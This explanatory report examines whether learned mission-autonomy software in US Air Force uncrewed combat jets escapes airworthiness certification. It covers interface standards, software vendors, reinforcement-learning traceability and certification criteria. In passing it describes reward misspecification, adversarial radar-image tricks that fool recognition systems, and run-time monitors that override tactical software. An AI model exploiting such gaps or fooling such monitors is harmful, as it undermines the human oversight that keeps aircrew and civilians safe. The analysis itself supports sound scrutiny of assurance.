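# Whether Learned Mission Autonomy in Uncrewed Combat Jets Falls Outside Airworthiness Review

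## What are mission autonomy and airworthiness review?

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies and fights alongside crewed fighters, under orders from a human. The US Air Force divides the software of these aircraft into two parts, which different companies can supply. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely. Mission autonomy turns a human's orders into tactical actions, such as intercepting a target, holding a position in a formation or using a sensor. Airworthiness review is the engineering examination a military authority uses to decide whether an aircraft is safe to fly. The Air Force holds that, because the two parts are separate, mission software can change without affecting the result of that review. Critics answer that nobody then certifies how the mission software behaves. Their objection is stronger when engineers trained the software on simulated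 combat instead of writing out its rules.

### The aircraft and their suppliers

The Air Force is interested in uncrewed jets mostly because its fighters are old and new ones are expensive. By 2022, roughly 80 per cent of its fighters had passed their designed service lives, according to *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a 2024 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The next crewed fighter looked likely to cost hundreds of millions of dollars apiece. Designers of an uncrewed jet can leave out life support, cockpit displays and the ejection seat. CSIS calls these aircraft "autonomous" only in the sense that they can follow orders and take part in complex missions without step-by-step instructions.

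General Atomics and Anduril build the first batch of aircraft, which the Air Force calls Increment 1. General Atomics' prototype is the YFQ-42A, and its production version is the FQ-42 Vengeance. Anduril's prototype is the YFQ-44A, and its production version is the FQ-44 Fury. The Air Force cleared both designs for production in June 2026 (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). It wants more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). Northrop Grumman has a rival airframe, Talon Blue, which had made its first flight by early October (Rogoway, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*).

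The Air Force buys the mission software under separate contracts. It announced a pool of six vendors: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won production options, which fund the first of two six-month rounds of competition. The Air Force plans to pick a primary provider for Increment 1 by summer 2027, but it can license software from any of the six over the next six years. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives operators a combat capability that matches their needs and feedback.

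Collins's mission autonomy software is called Sidekick, Shield AI's is Hivemind and Anduril's is Lattice. Sidekick made its first CCA flight on the YFQ-42A in February 2026, and Hivemind made its first on the YFQ-44A the same month. Shield AI reported in *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) that Hivemind had completed every test point. During an early YFQ-44A flight, operators switched from Hivemind to Lattice, which then flew the same test points, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. The software that makes an aircraft's tactical choices can therefore change mid-sortie while the airframe and its flight autonomy stay the same.

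Progress since then has been quick. In April the Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group that works out tactics for the new jets, ran an exercise with the YFQ-44A in California. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) describes it as a shift towards earlier, operator-driven experiments. Both types flew beside crewed fighters over the summer, but no fighter controlled one until early October, when an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to D'Urso (2026) in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. An F-22 pilot had commanded an older combat drone, General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger, a year before, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). In November Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation and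 carried out tactics for air combat beyond visual range, in which the opponents are too far apart to see each other, according to Stassis (2026) in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

At the start of December, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew roughly 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, expected the CCAs to play a small part in it (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). As of 5 December there were no results.

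### One order, from the pilot to the control surfaces

Suppose an F-22 pilot wants a CCA to intercept an unidentified aircraft. The pilot selects the aircraft on a screen, which was a tablet in the 2025 trial with the MQ-20, and sends the order over a data link. Bartlett hoped to learn at Emerald Flag, among other things, whether "the button I push to say 'target'" works properly. The pilot's order specifies a goal but includes almost no instructions on how to fly.

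Mission autonomy on board the CCA receives the order and decides how to carry it out. It has to choose a course that will meet the other aircraft, a speed and height, when to switch on the radar, and a position that keeps clear of friendly aircraft. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the experimental unit, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he thinks of this software as "essentially the pilot in the seat". Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force pairs F-22 fighter with MQ-20 combat drone* describes a later sortie in which the F-22 pilot commanded the MQ-20 to follow waypoints, fly a combat air patrol (guarding an assigned piece of sky) and engage an airborne threat.

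Mission autonomy steers the aircraft indirectly, by sending requests to flight autonomy across a standard interface that the government owns, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). A request might be to turn to heading 070, climb to 30,000 feet and hold a certain speed. Flight autonomy, which comes from the aircraft's maker, compares the request with what the aircraft is doing and works out the bank angle, pull-up and thrust needed. In most modern fly-by-wire aircraft, this layer also keeps demands inside the stall and structural limits. Control laws, the equations at the bottom of the stack, convert the result into angles for the control surfaces, and actuators move the surfaces to those angles. Sensors measure the aircraft's response, and the loop repeats many times a second. As the target moves, mission autonomy sends new requests.

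Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter acquisition, described flight autonomy as "just the basic things that make sure that the aircraft flies and it's safe". Shield AI makes the same distinction but uses a different term. *Beyond the Airframe* (Bradley, 2026) defines "platform autonomy" as what keeps the jet stable, controlled and airworthy, while mission autonomy makes the tactical decisions. That definition assigns airworthiness entirely to platform autonomy. However, it is a supplier's division of the work, and it cannot by itself establish that every hazard is confined to platform autonomy.

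Engineers can also draw the line between mission software and flight control elsewhere. The Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR (2026), reports that Shield AI and the Navy validated the control laws of the BQM-177A, a Navy target drone, along with some basic autonomous behaviours, before the aircraft flew a mission out of its remote operator's sight. Shield AI, which supplied the mission software, also worked on the layer beneath it.

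The human's share of the work may shrink further. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned in December that operators already face "a massive cognitive load" and that CCAs will give them more data to handle. Cropsey wants a simpler interface. If that means operators give shorter orders, mission autonomy will make more of the choices that turn an order into a manoeuvre.

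### What an airworthiness review judges

An air system is airworthy if a designated authority judges that it can safely attain, sustain and end flight within approved limits. For an uncrewed jet, the system includes the control station and data link as well as the aircraft. An authority might first let a prototype fly only below a certain speed and only over a test range, then relax those limits as evidence arrives.

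Airworthiness review covers safety of flight, meaning the hazards that flying the aircraft poses to people, property, other aircraft and the aircraft itself. An uncrewed jet has no crew aboard to endanger, but it can still fall on a house or hit the fighter next to it. Other testers separately assess how well the aircraft fights.

Permission to use the airspace is also separate. The Federal Aviation Administration restricts where uncrewed aircraft, including military ones, may fly. Trevithick and Altman infer that the Air Force needed special clearances for the December trip to Florida and that it sent crewed chase planes along.

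For each type of aircraft, the authority and the programme office agree on a certification basis, which is the list of criteria, standards and methods of proof they will use to judge whether that type is airworthy. One entry might require the wing to bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and require engineers to prove this by bending a real wing to that load. The list determines what the reviewers examine, so if it contains no criterion about how an aircraft picks its place in a formation, no one has to prove anything about that.

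A safety-critical function is one whose failure or wrong operation could cause death, serious injury or loss of an aircraft. Such functions require the most evidence. Setting the angle of the tail surfaces is safety-critical, while choosing a radar mode ordinarily is not. Choosing a position a few hundred feet from a crewed fighter is harder to classify. In his account of the first flights, Jensen said the unit treated the new mission software like a student pilot and began with basic questions, including "Can you avoid other aircraft?" That question concerns flight safety, and the unit evidently thought the answer depended in part on the mission software. Flight autonomy may well provide a backstop against collisions, so the remark does not settle which software is responsible for avoiding them.

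CSIS identifies flight certification as often the slowest step in updating an aircraft's software, so slow that governments and companies prefer to freeze the code once it is certified. This delay makes an architecture that confines the certified part to one side of an interface appealing.

### Trained tactics and the traceability problem

Mission software can follow rules that an engineer wrote, such as pursuing a target if it turns away and is within a set range. It can also contain learned behaviour, which comes from a model trained on data or simulation. Models usually learn tactics through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error on a very large scale.

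Training takes place in a simulator. At each moment, the simulator supplies the aircraft's own speed, height and heading, and the opponent's position and motion. A policy, now usually a neural network, turns those numbers into an action, such as a turn rate or a change of speed. The simulator then moves both aircraft forward by a fraction of a second and returns a score, called the reward. For an intercept, engineers might give points for closing in behind the target, subtract a few for wasting fuel and subtract many for hitting the ground. After each batch of simulated fights, a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that actions that tended to precede high scores become more likely.

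In symbols, let *r*ₜ be the reward at step *t*, and let γ be a discount factor slightly below one, which makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the weights θ that maximise

E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … ],

where E is the average over the fights that the simulator generates when the policy with weights θ is flying. A policy can do very well by this measure and still behave badly in a rare encounter, because an average hides rare cases. The formula is also silent about situations that the simulator never produced. And if the engineers forgot to score something that any pilot takes for granted, such as staying out of a wingman's path, nothing in the training pushes the policy towards it.

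Conventional flight software starts from written requirements, such as that the aircraft must level off before it descends below 1,000 feet. Engineers break that requirement into more detailed ones, then write code and tests for each. A reviewer can then trace any line of code back to its requirement, or trace a requirement forward to its code and tests. Code that traces to no requirement is a defect, or at least needs an explanation.

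A trained policy has no lines of code that implement the level-off requirement. A small network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and four outputs has 72,196 adjustable numbers. Nearly all of them can influence every action, and none represents the requirement on its own. Engineers can still trace the program that runs the network, the simulator and the reward formula. They can also run the finished policy through a million simulated dives and count how often it levels off. But a reviewer can't work out from the network's numbers, as they could from ordinary code, what it will do in cases that nobody tested.

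Randomness is a separate problem from traceability. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes the learned software in one flight programme as "non-deterministic". Engineers can often make such software deterministic by freezing the weights and always taking the policy's top-ranked action, so that the same input gives the same output, but this doesn't make the network any easier to trace.

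Pilots face a similar difficulty after landing. Jensen wants to ask a large language model why the autonomy did what it did at a given moment, much as pilots debrief one another. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory is building a debriefing tool called ARCADE with feedback from the experimental unit. In the laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE*, one of the tool's developers concedes that it is subject to hallucination and bias, which are common problems with language models. Even an accurate debrief would cover only the flight just completed, and a reviewer who has to approve future flights needs something more general.

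### How much of the software is learned?

The best-documented case of learned tactics in a fighter is the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for research, with safety pilots aboard. Machine-learning agents flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, this was the first use of machine-learning-based autonomy in flight-critical systems, and the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights. The X-62A's learned software worked inside the flight-critical part of the system, whereas the CCA programme's division is supposed to keep tactical software out of that part.

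Shield AI took part in that work, and its case study of the X-62A flights, *Autonomy for the World*, reports that the company built its Hivemind agents with reinforcement learning "where appropriate" and tested them in a structured sequence before they flew. The defence publisher Janes reports that Shield AI also bought Heron Systems, which had applied reinforcement learning to jet aircraft. So Hivemind has had learned components in at least one fighter. How far the version on the YFQ-44A relies on them is not public. In TWZ's *The Revolution Of AI-Enabled Autonomous Piloting With Shield AI's Brandon Tseng*, a company co-founder called Hivemind "self-driving technology for aircraft". Self-driving systems commonly mix trained networks with written rules, and the phrase "where appropriate" suggests that Hivemind does too.

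Less is known about Sidekick. In General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*, a Collins executive praises its "broad spectrum of combat-relevant behaviors". *Collins Aerospace's Sidekick CMA software brings collaboration to manned, unmanned platforms* (Cushman, 2025) describes a standalone product for coordinated decision-making across several types of aircraft. Engineers could produce software that fits either description by training it or by writing rules. The same is true of Lattice, which Air & Space Forces Magazine calls "AI flight software", because people in the field have long applied the label "AI" to hand-written rules as well.

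Public evidence does not show that any CCA mission software is wholly scripted. Companies withhold some information for commercial reasons, and the government withholds some too. In 2024, the Air Force would not name its five mission-software contractors because of classification. The argument about learned tactics is therefore well supported for the X-62A and rests on a reasonable inference for Hivemind, but it applies to Sidekick and Lattice only if their tactics are learned.

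Learned tactics are likely to spread anyway. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is preparing to take up combat at longer distances. Hivemind rehearsed that kind of longer-range combat with its formation of CCAs in November.

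## What exactly is claimed, and what do critics object to?

The broadest official claim is that two technical standards "allow for rapid updates to mission software without impacting airworthiness" because they decouple mission systems from safety-critical ones. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center made this claim in one sentence of *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, a press release that Air Force Materiel Command dates to 28 July 2026. The Air Force published both standards that day. One is A-GRA, and the other is the Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA), which covers the sensors, processors and other mission equipment of many aircraft types, including crewed ones.

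Six weeks earlier, Liu and Noble, the two officials in charge of these standards, had been more careful. In *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (2026), they promised "no airworthiness impacts for updates" under AMS GRA, but only "reduced airworthiness impacts" for A-GRA. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a briefing from the previous May, likewise says that A-GRA "minimizes" the effect on airworthiness of adding a new capability.

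A-GRA is the standard that matters for a CCA's tactics because it sits between mission autonomy and flight autonomy. The briefings' terms, "reduced" and "minimizes," allow for some updates that affect airworthiness, while the release's "without impacting" allows for none. The two briefings are probably a better guide than the release, since they agree across thirteen months and a chief engineer co-presented the later one. Whoever drafted the release may have merged two bullet points, or the Air Force may have grown more confident over the summer. Neither briefing specifies which updates would still need attention.

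At a symposium in February 2026, Col. Helfrich distinguished flight autonomy from mission autonomy. He defined flight autonomy as the parts "highly coupled with your flight and safety critical software" and mission autonomy as what a pilot would normally bring to the fight, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's transcript, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). He said that separating them lets the programme revise mission autonomy quickly or replace it, but he did not mention airworthiness. "Highly coupled" is a matter of degree, so his definition leaves room for mission autonomy to have a looser connection to safety-critical software. In a U.S. Air Force release from earlier that month, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, officials praised A-GRA for encouraging competition between vendors and did not mention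 airworthiness either.

Journalists connected the separation to airworthiness before the Air Force's press office did. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote in its symposium report, *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, that the separation allows frequent updates without endangering the aircraft's basic safety and airworthiness. DroneXL (2026) wrote "without jeopardizing flight certification" and compared mission software to smartphone apps. Smith (2026) repeated the July release's claim almost unchanged in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*. These articles show how people in the field understand the policy, but they add no evidence that it works.

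### What A-GRA puts on each side

Under the 2025 briefing, the aircraft's maker is responsible for building the flight autonomy and integrating the supplier's mission autonomy into the vehicle. General Atomics therefore had to integrate Collins's Sidekick into the YFQ-42A.

DroneXL lists targeting logic, manoeuvre selection and task execution on the mission side. In Jensen's experimental unit, the software also has to avoid other aircraft and stay inside its assigned airspace.

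The two sides exchange messages. Liu and Noble describe A-GRA as a "platform agnostic messaging standard", and the connections they list also include the human's command station and the aircraft's mission systems. A-GRA's public release comes with an interface document, a test harness and packages for a related standard, the Universal Command and Control Interface. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI)* (2024) defines that standard as a set of messages for machine-to-machine, mission-level command of airborne systems.

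A messaging standard fixes the form of a request. Software at the receiving end can check the form and reject an impossible heading, such as 400 degrees. A heading of 070 degrees passes the same check even if there is a mountain in that direction.

A common message format also doesn't stop a fault in one program from disabling another. Engineers have to isolate the programs, for instance by running them on separate computers or giving each a protected share of one computer's memory and processing time. Both briefings list isolation between flight-critical and mission equipment as a feature of AMS GRA, but they don't make clear whether the CCAs use AMS GRA too. An aircraft maker could isolate the programs by its own methods, and the Air Force's reasoning might then still hold for a CCA, but the proof would have to come from that aircraft's design rather than from A-GRA.

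The Air Force wants the separation mainly for speed. Col. John Dayton, who led the architecture office before Liu, called the approach "mission autonomy sold separately". He reported that engineers using the standard had replaced a human-machine interface in under five hours, a job that once took four months (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). They did this in a laboratory, and the interface was the operator's display and controls, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly tactics can be changed. The Air Force's public page for the standard, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, advertises swaps of autonomy software between aircraft "in hours rather than months". It also advertises tactical updates across the entire uncrewed fleet at once, which means a bad update would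 reach every aircraft as quickly as a good one.

### Changing the software in flight and overnight

On 24 February 2026, the YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's Hivemind to Anduril's Lattice in mid-flight over the Mojave desert. The aircraft took off and flew itself to a designated point before Hivemind took over, and it landed safely after the Lattice portion of the flight. Shield AI says Hivemind's tasks included "mid-mission updates and initial operational behaviors", according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026). The same article reports an earlier switch between Hivemind and a government-owned program on General Atomics' MQ-20.

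Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the Air Force was not considering Lattice for Increment 1 at that point. Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026) confirms that Lattice had a production option by June. The standard had evidently let a late entrant compete, which is much of what the Air Force wanted from it.

The flight is less useful as evidence about airworthiness. Anduril's own account, in ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026), describes months of joint work to integrate Hivemind with the flight control software. Engineers tested the combination in many simulations, then with real aircraft hardware in the loop, before anyone flew it. Lattice came from Anduril, which built the aircraft, so the switch was between two packages whose makers had prepared them for this particular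 jet. The February flight did not involve loading a package that nobody had flown before.

Jensen would like to get much closer to that. At the symposium he described a "dream" in which his unit flies a sortie, dislikes something the aircraft did, debriefs the flight and sends the problem to the vendor. By the next morning, new software makes the aircraft behave as the unit wants. He said this "might be a little ways off" but thought it achievable. Helfrich, on the same panel, said the software delivered on the first day would be a minimum viable product and that vendors would keep improving it in response to operators' feedback.

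Jensen described his unit's job as learning and iterating "rather than worrying about validation and verification of system requirements", but others do test mission software. The vendors run developmental tests with a specialist test force at Edwards Air Force Base, and the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026) reports that airmen of the 412th Test Wing ran the programmes that validated A-GRA. It is unclear who would check a new load overnight, and how much of this testing would fit between an afternoon debrief and a morning take-off.

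Learned behaviour makes the overnight fix harder to check. Suppose the unit dislikes how an aircraft joins a formation. An engineer can change a hand-written joining rule and retest whatever depends on it. But if the rule is spread through a neural network's weights, retraining may also alter how the aircraft breaks off an intercept, and the only way to find out is to retest all its behaviours. A vendor could run thousands of simulated sorties in a night. Helfrich said that Hivemind and Sidekick had both flown much as they did in simulation, though the team was still learning how to account for winds and wind shear.

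A flight-autonomy repair took longer after a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) describes a joint review with the Air Force, a software correction and a "stringent evaluation" by technical authorities before flights resumed on 21 May. Six weeks after an accident is not a fair benchmark for a routine update, but the involvement of technical authorities gives some idea of the review the Air Force hopes to avoid for its mission software.

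The crash also complicates the critics' case, because the fault was in the autopilot software, which airworthiness review is meant to cover. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* notes that the autopilot is part of flight autonomy.

### Three ways to read the claim

"Without impacting airworthiness" could describe three quite different policies.

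No official statement supports the most alarming reading, which is that mission autonomy is exempt from review and that reviewers certify the airframe and its flight autonomy without ever looking at the tactical software. The word "minimizes" would be an odd choice if mission software by definition had no effect on airworthiness, and the aircraft's maker has to integrate that software in any case.

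It could instead mean that reviewers examine the complete aircraft once, including its mission software, and that later versions of the software do not reopen their decision. This reading fits the official wording best, because the July sentence is about updates, and an update implies an earlier version that somebody accepted. But if reviewers accepted a trained policy because of how it behaved, a retrained policy is not what they accepted. To cover later versions, their approval would have to be based on something that stays fixed between them, such as the interface or a set of limits on what the software can request.

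The remaining possibility is that reviewers leave mission software unexamined because a certified layer beneath it contains it, blocking any dangerous request. Liu and Noble's explanation for AMS GRA, that "flight/safety is isolated from mission systems", suggests something similar. But isolation keeps a crashed mission program from freezing the autopilot, whereas containment would have to stop a properly working one from flying the jet into a ridge. The official statements describe isolation but do not mention a layer that blocks dangerous requests.

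The sources therefore support the reading that updates leave the original decision in place, though for A-GRA they support only the weaker reading that most updates affect little of it. They don't show whether anyone judged the mission software's behaviour in the first place.

### The argument in four premises

The Air Force has not published its reasoning step by step. To conclude that mission software can change quickly without leaving a gap in scrutiny, it needs something like the following:

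1. The interface truly separates mission autonomy from flight autonomy.
2. Airworthiness review covers only safety of flight.
3. Mission software cannot cause a flight hazard that gets past the boundary.
4. Other reviews cover whatever else could go wrong.

The July sentence concerns only airworthiness, so it does not depend on the other reviews. Those reviews matter once someone infers that rapid updates are acceptable overall.

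Critics may reject only some of these premises, and what they ask for depends on which ones. Those who think tactical software can cause a collision will want airworthiness reviewers to examine more of it. Critics worried about targeting may agree that airworthiness engineers are the wrong people to judge it, but object that no one else has the job.

The full objection is that software can choose a combat jet's manoeuvres, formation positions and targets without anyone having certified how it behaves. No named critic appears to have published the objection in full, though somebody may have made it in a less visible forum. Critics who have written under their own names attack parts of the argument, mostly for other reasons.

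Matt George doubts that the interface separates flight autonomy from mission autonomy. He founded Merlin, which is building a "non-human pilot" for a wide variety of aircraft. In *How to do autonomous flight right* (2024), he divided autonomy into functional skills (flying, navigating and communicating) and tactical ones such as dogfighting and swarming. Having the customer combine the two from separate products would be "incredibly difficult to do—maybe impossible", he wrote, because each depends too heavily on the other. He recommended a single system that does both, which is roughly what Merlin sells.

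The February flight answered much of George's objection, because two companies' mission software flew on one aircraft. Shield AI's Ben Bradley also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that fitting Hivemind to a new platform takes only weeks. But products can be easy to combine and still depend on each other for safety. If a CCA loses some engine power, its mission software needs data showing that the planned intercept is no longer possible. FLYING's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* reports that Merlin itself has worked on this kind of problem for A-GRA by detecting faults, recovering from failures and adapting the mission. George's point still holds in a more modest form, as a reason to examine what information each side needs about the other.

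Airworthiness broadly covers only safety of flight, but that includes the safety of other aircraft, so it takes in more of the mission software than the premise suggests. Jensen imagined a strike package of 150 aircraft in which the CCAs have their own block of airspace. He said every other pilot must be able to trust them to stay in it, and he wanted to be sure that a CCA heading home would not stray into someone else's block. If mission autonomy chooses the route home, part of its behaviour is a flight-safety matter even on the narrowest definition. Jensen was explaining how crews build trust, not objecting to the policy. Whether reviewers must consider such behaviour depends on the criteria in the military's airworthiness handbook.

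**Can mission software cause a hazard past the boundary?** A panelist quoted in Aerospace America's *Global Panel Addresses Tough Questions as Collaborative AI-Enabled Aircraft Programs Advance* said that an aircraft approaching to land in civil airspace has to follow a prescribed route, and "you really don't want AI" to decide on its own to change altitude. The panelist was content to give AI more freedom elsewhere. An unexpected climb would be well within the jet's structural limits, so flight autonomy might allow it. The Air Force's best reply would be run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor overrides the tactical software before it breaks a safety limit, but this would work only if the monitor's limits included the approach route.

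In *Ready, Fire, Aim*, published in summer 2025, Browne, Harp and two other Air Force officers made a more general case against trusting this software. Three of the four hold flight-test degrees from the Air Force's test pilot school. They argued that tactical autonomy perceives its surroundings poorly, lacks realistic training data, and can be fooled by simple tricks. The perception problem clearly bears on airworthiness, though they did not make that argument themselves. They noted that a fighter's displays can show aircraft that aren't there and miss ones that are. If a mission program wrongly treats occupied airspace as empty, it may send flight autonomy a valid request to fly through it.

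Some of their pessimism is now out of date. They called the Air Force's vision "fantastical in the near-term", but CCAs have since flown in formation and rehearsed combat beyond visual range. Their evidence about learned software in unfamiliar conditions has held up better. In one case they cite, an automated breast-cancer detector fell from 93 to 70 per cent accuracy when researchers moved the unchanged software to another hospital, because of differences in such things as lighting and photography.

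**Do other reviews cover the rest?** The officers' third problem is the most relevant here because it concerns targeting. They cite a study in which tiny alterations to radar images caused recognition systems to misidentify military vehicles up to 64 per cent of the time. Systems often report high confidence in such wrong answers. An aircraft could make the same mistake while flying safely, so an airworthiness review would have no reason to catch it, and some other review would have to. Jensen describes mission autonomy as the pilot in the seat, which suggests looking to the process that certifies human pilots, since airworthiness engineers don't certify them either.

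The officers also objected to how the Air Force reports its tests. After a May 2024 flight in the X-62A, the research F-16, with the then Air Force secretary aboard, a press release stated that nobody had touched the controls during the flight. Browne and colleagues found that the AI had been active for only parts of it. The AI could not take off, set up the dogfight or land, and during the fight the opposing aircraft continuously sent it high-quality data. The Air Force corrected the release after they queried it.

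## Do the airworthiness rules exempt mission software?

None of the Air Force's main airworthiness rules exempts mission software. The rules require more evidence for software that could do more harm if it went wrong, so a program that holds formation beside a crewed fighter needs far more evidence than one that picks a radar mode, even if one company supplies both. However, the rules let engineers find that a particular update has nothing to do with airworthiness, and a short signed record then completes the process.

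### What the handbook covers

The criteria come from the U.S. Department of Defense handbook *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (MIL-HDBK-516C), which applies to all air systems, crewed and uncrewed. Standards catalogues still list the December 2014 edition as the latest, but the Air Force, which maintains the handbook for the department, can amend individual criteria through change notices.

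The handbook is guidance, and nobody can cite it as a requirement. Its criteria take effect when a programme adopts them in its certification basis. Under *Airworthiness* (2024), the U.S. Air Force's binding instruction, the programme's chief engineer draws up the certification basis and the technical airworthiness authority approves it. This authority is the independent official who judges whether designs are safe to fly, a post held by the director of engineering at the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center. The center also issued the July press release about updates "without impacting airworthiness".

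For an uncrewed aircraft, reviewers can leave out only the danger to aircrew on board. They can also consider where the aircraft will fly and how expendable it is, so a jet that the Air Force is willing to lose over a test range might be held to a lower standard than one that crosses the country. But the CCA's expendability doesn't lower the standard for protecting a crewed fighter beside it.

Three of the handbook's technical sections matter most for mission software. The system safety section calls for a programme that finds and tracks hazards from hardware, software and human operators. The avionics section covers whether the sensors, processors and data links are adequate for safe flight. The section on computer systems and software traces each of the aircraft's safety-critical functions through the equipment and code that support it. No section is devoted to tactical decisions. The armaments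 section covers carrying and releasing weapons safely, and other reviews deal with the choice of target.

Mission software is part of what airworthiness reviewers judge. The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Process Overview and Terminology* (2021) defines an air vehicle to include its applications software, fire control, weapons delivery and automatic flight control. An uncrewed system also includes its control station, which can be aboard another aircraft, so the tablet an F-22 pilot uses to give a CCA orders is probably part of the CCA system.

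The same glossary limits safety-critical functions to those whose faults "will directly result" in a catastrophic or critical mishap. The word "directly" gives a supplier some room to argue that, because mission autonomy only sends requests, a collision would be an indirect result of a bad request.

The definition of a safety-critical function thread weakens this argument. The thread is the full set of components, and of interactions between them, that a safety-critical function needs in order to work. If keeping clear of other aircraft is such a function, and flight autonomy depends on mission autonomy to know where those aircraft are, then mission autonomy belongs to the thread and engineers have to verify its contribution. If flight autonomy can avoid traffic using only its own sensors, mission autonomy may fall outside the thread. Engineers have to trace what the function depends on,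 because knowing which side of A-GRA the software sits on doesn't settle the question.

Air Force guidance on processors follows the same logic. Programs on different cores of a multicore chip can compete for shared memory and delay one another. The U.S. Air Force's *Multicore Processor Environments Supporting Safety Critical Functions* therefore sets out additional software checks for such a chip when it supports a safety-critical function, regardless of who wrote the code.

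A harder problem is that most of the criteria were written for aircraft with pilots. *Tailoring an Airworthiness Document to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a Virginia Tech thesis, sorts the statements in MIL-HDBK-516C into those directly relevant, indirectly relevant and irrelevant to uncrewed aircraft, and suggests new wording for the indirectly relevant ones. In a crewed jet, the pilot's judgement is largely an operational matter, which the Air Force handles by requiring qualified aircrew. When software makes the same judgements, they become part of the design, which the technical authority assesses. The handbook probably contains few criteria for assessing judgements made by software, because it was written with pilots in mind.

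### Mission-critical software can also be safety-critical

Calling software "mission software" does not settle whether it is safety-critical. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), distinguishes mission-critical from safety-critical systems by the loss their designers most want to prevent, which is failure to do the job in a mission-critical system and harm to people in a safety-critical one.

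One of the white paper's examples is a reconnaissance drone whose pictures matter more than its return. Losing the data may be the worst hazard for such a drone, so its designers duplicate the equipment that records and transmits it. If the drone loses contact, it can circle until the link returns, even at the risk of running out of fuel. That would be a poor plan for an aircraft with people aboard or one in contested airspace.

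AIAA's task force nonetheless concluded that mission-critical systems need many of the same strong assurances as safety-critical ones. A function can also be both. For example, a CCA's position in a formation determines what its radar can see, which matters to the mission, and how close it comes to a crewed fighter, which matters to safety. The term "mission autonomy" describes the software's purpose, so software with that label may still pose safety hazards.

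The white paper also lists as an unsolved research problem how to design layers of autonomy that engineers can swap and verify while keeping the whole system safe. This problem bears closely on A-GRA. Eight months after the paper appeared, the YFQ-44A changed software mid-flight, which demonstrated that the software could be swapped but not that it could be verified quickly.

### Fitting the criteria to one jet

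The next step is tailoring, which means working out how each handbook criterion applies to a particular aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Development of an Airworthiness Certification Basis* (2011), a bulletin since replaced, explains this by comparing certification to a high jump. The criterion is that the athlete must clear the bar, and it is fixed. The standard is the height of the bar, which can differ between a fighter and a tanker. The method of compliance is how the athlete proves the jump, perhaps with a measured test or evidence from a similar earlier jump.

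Under that bulletin, engineers could leave out a criterion only if they explained why it did not apply. A sample entry leaves out protection against electromagnetic pulse because the aircraft's mission does not require it. Engineers could not leave out a criterion because the design would fail it. If the current bulletin keeps this principle, a programme must keep any applicable software criterion that a neural network would fail, record the failure and deal with the resulting risk.

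Tailoring can also add criteria. The 2011 bulletin let programmes write their own where the handbook had nothing suitable, so a CCA programme could have added a criterion that the aircraft stay inside an assigned block of airspace. That would have brought a tactical behaviour into the airworthiness review without changing the handbook.

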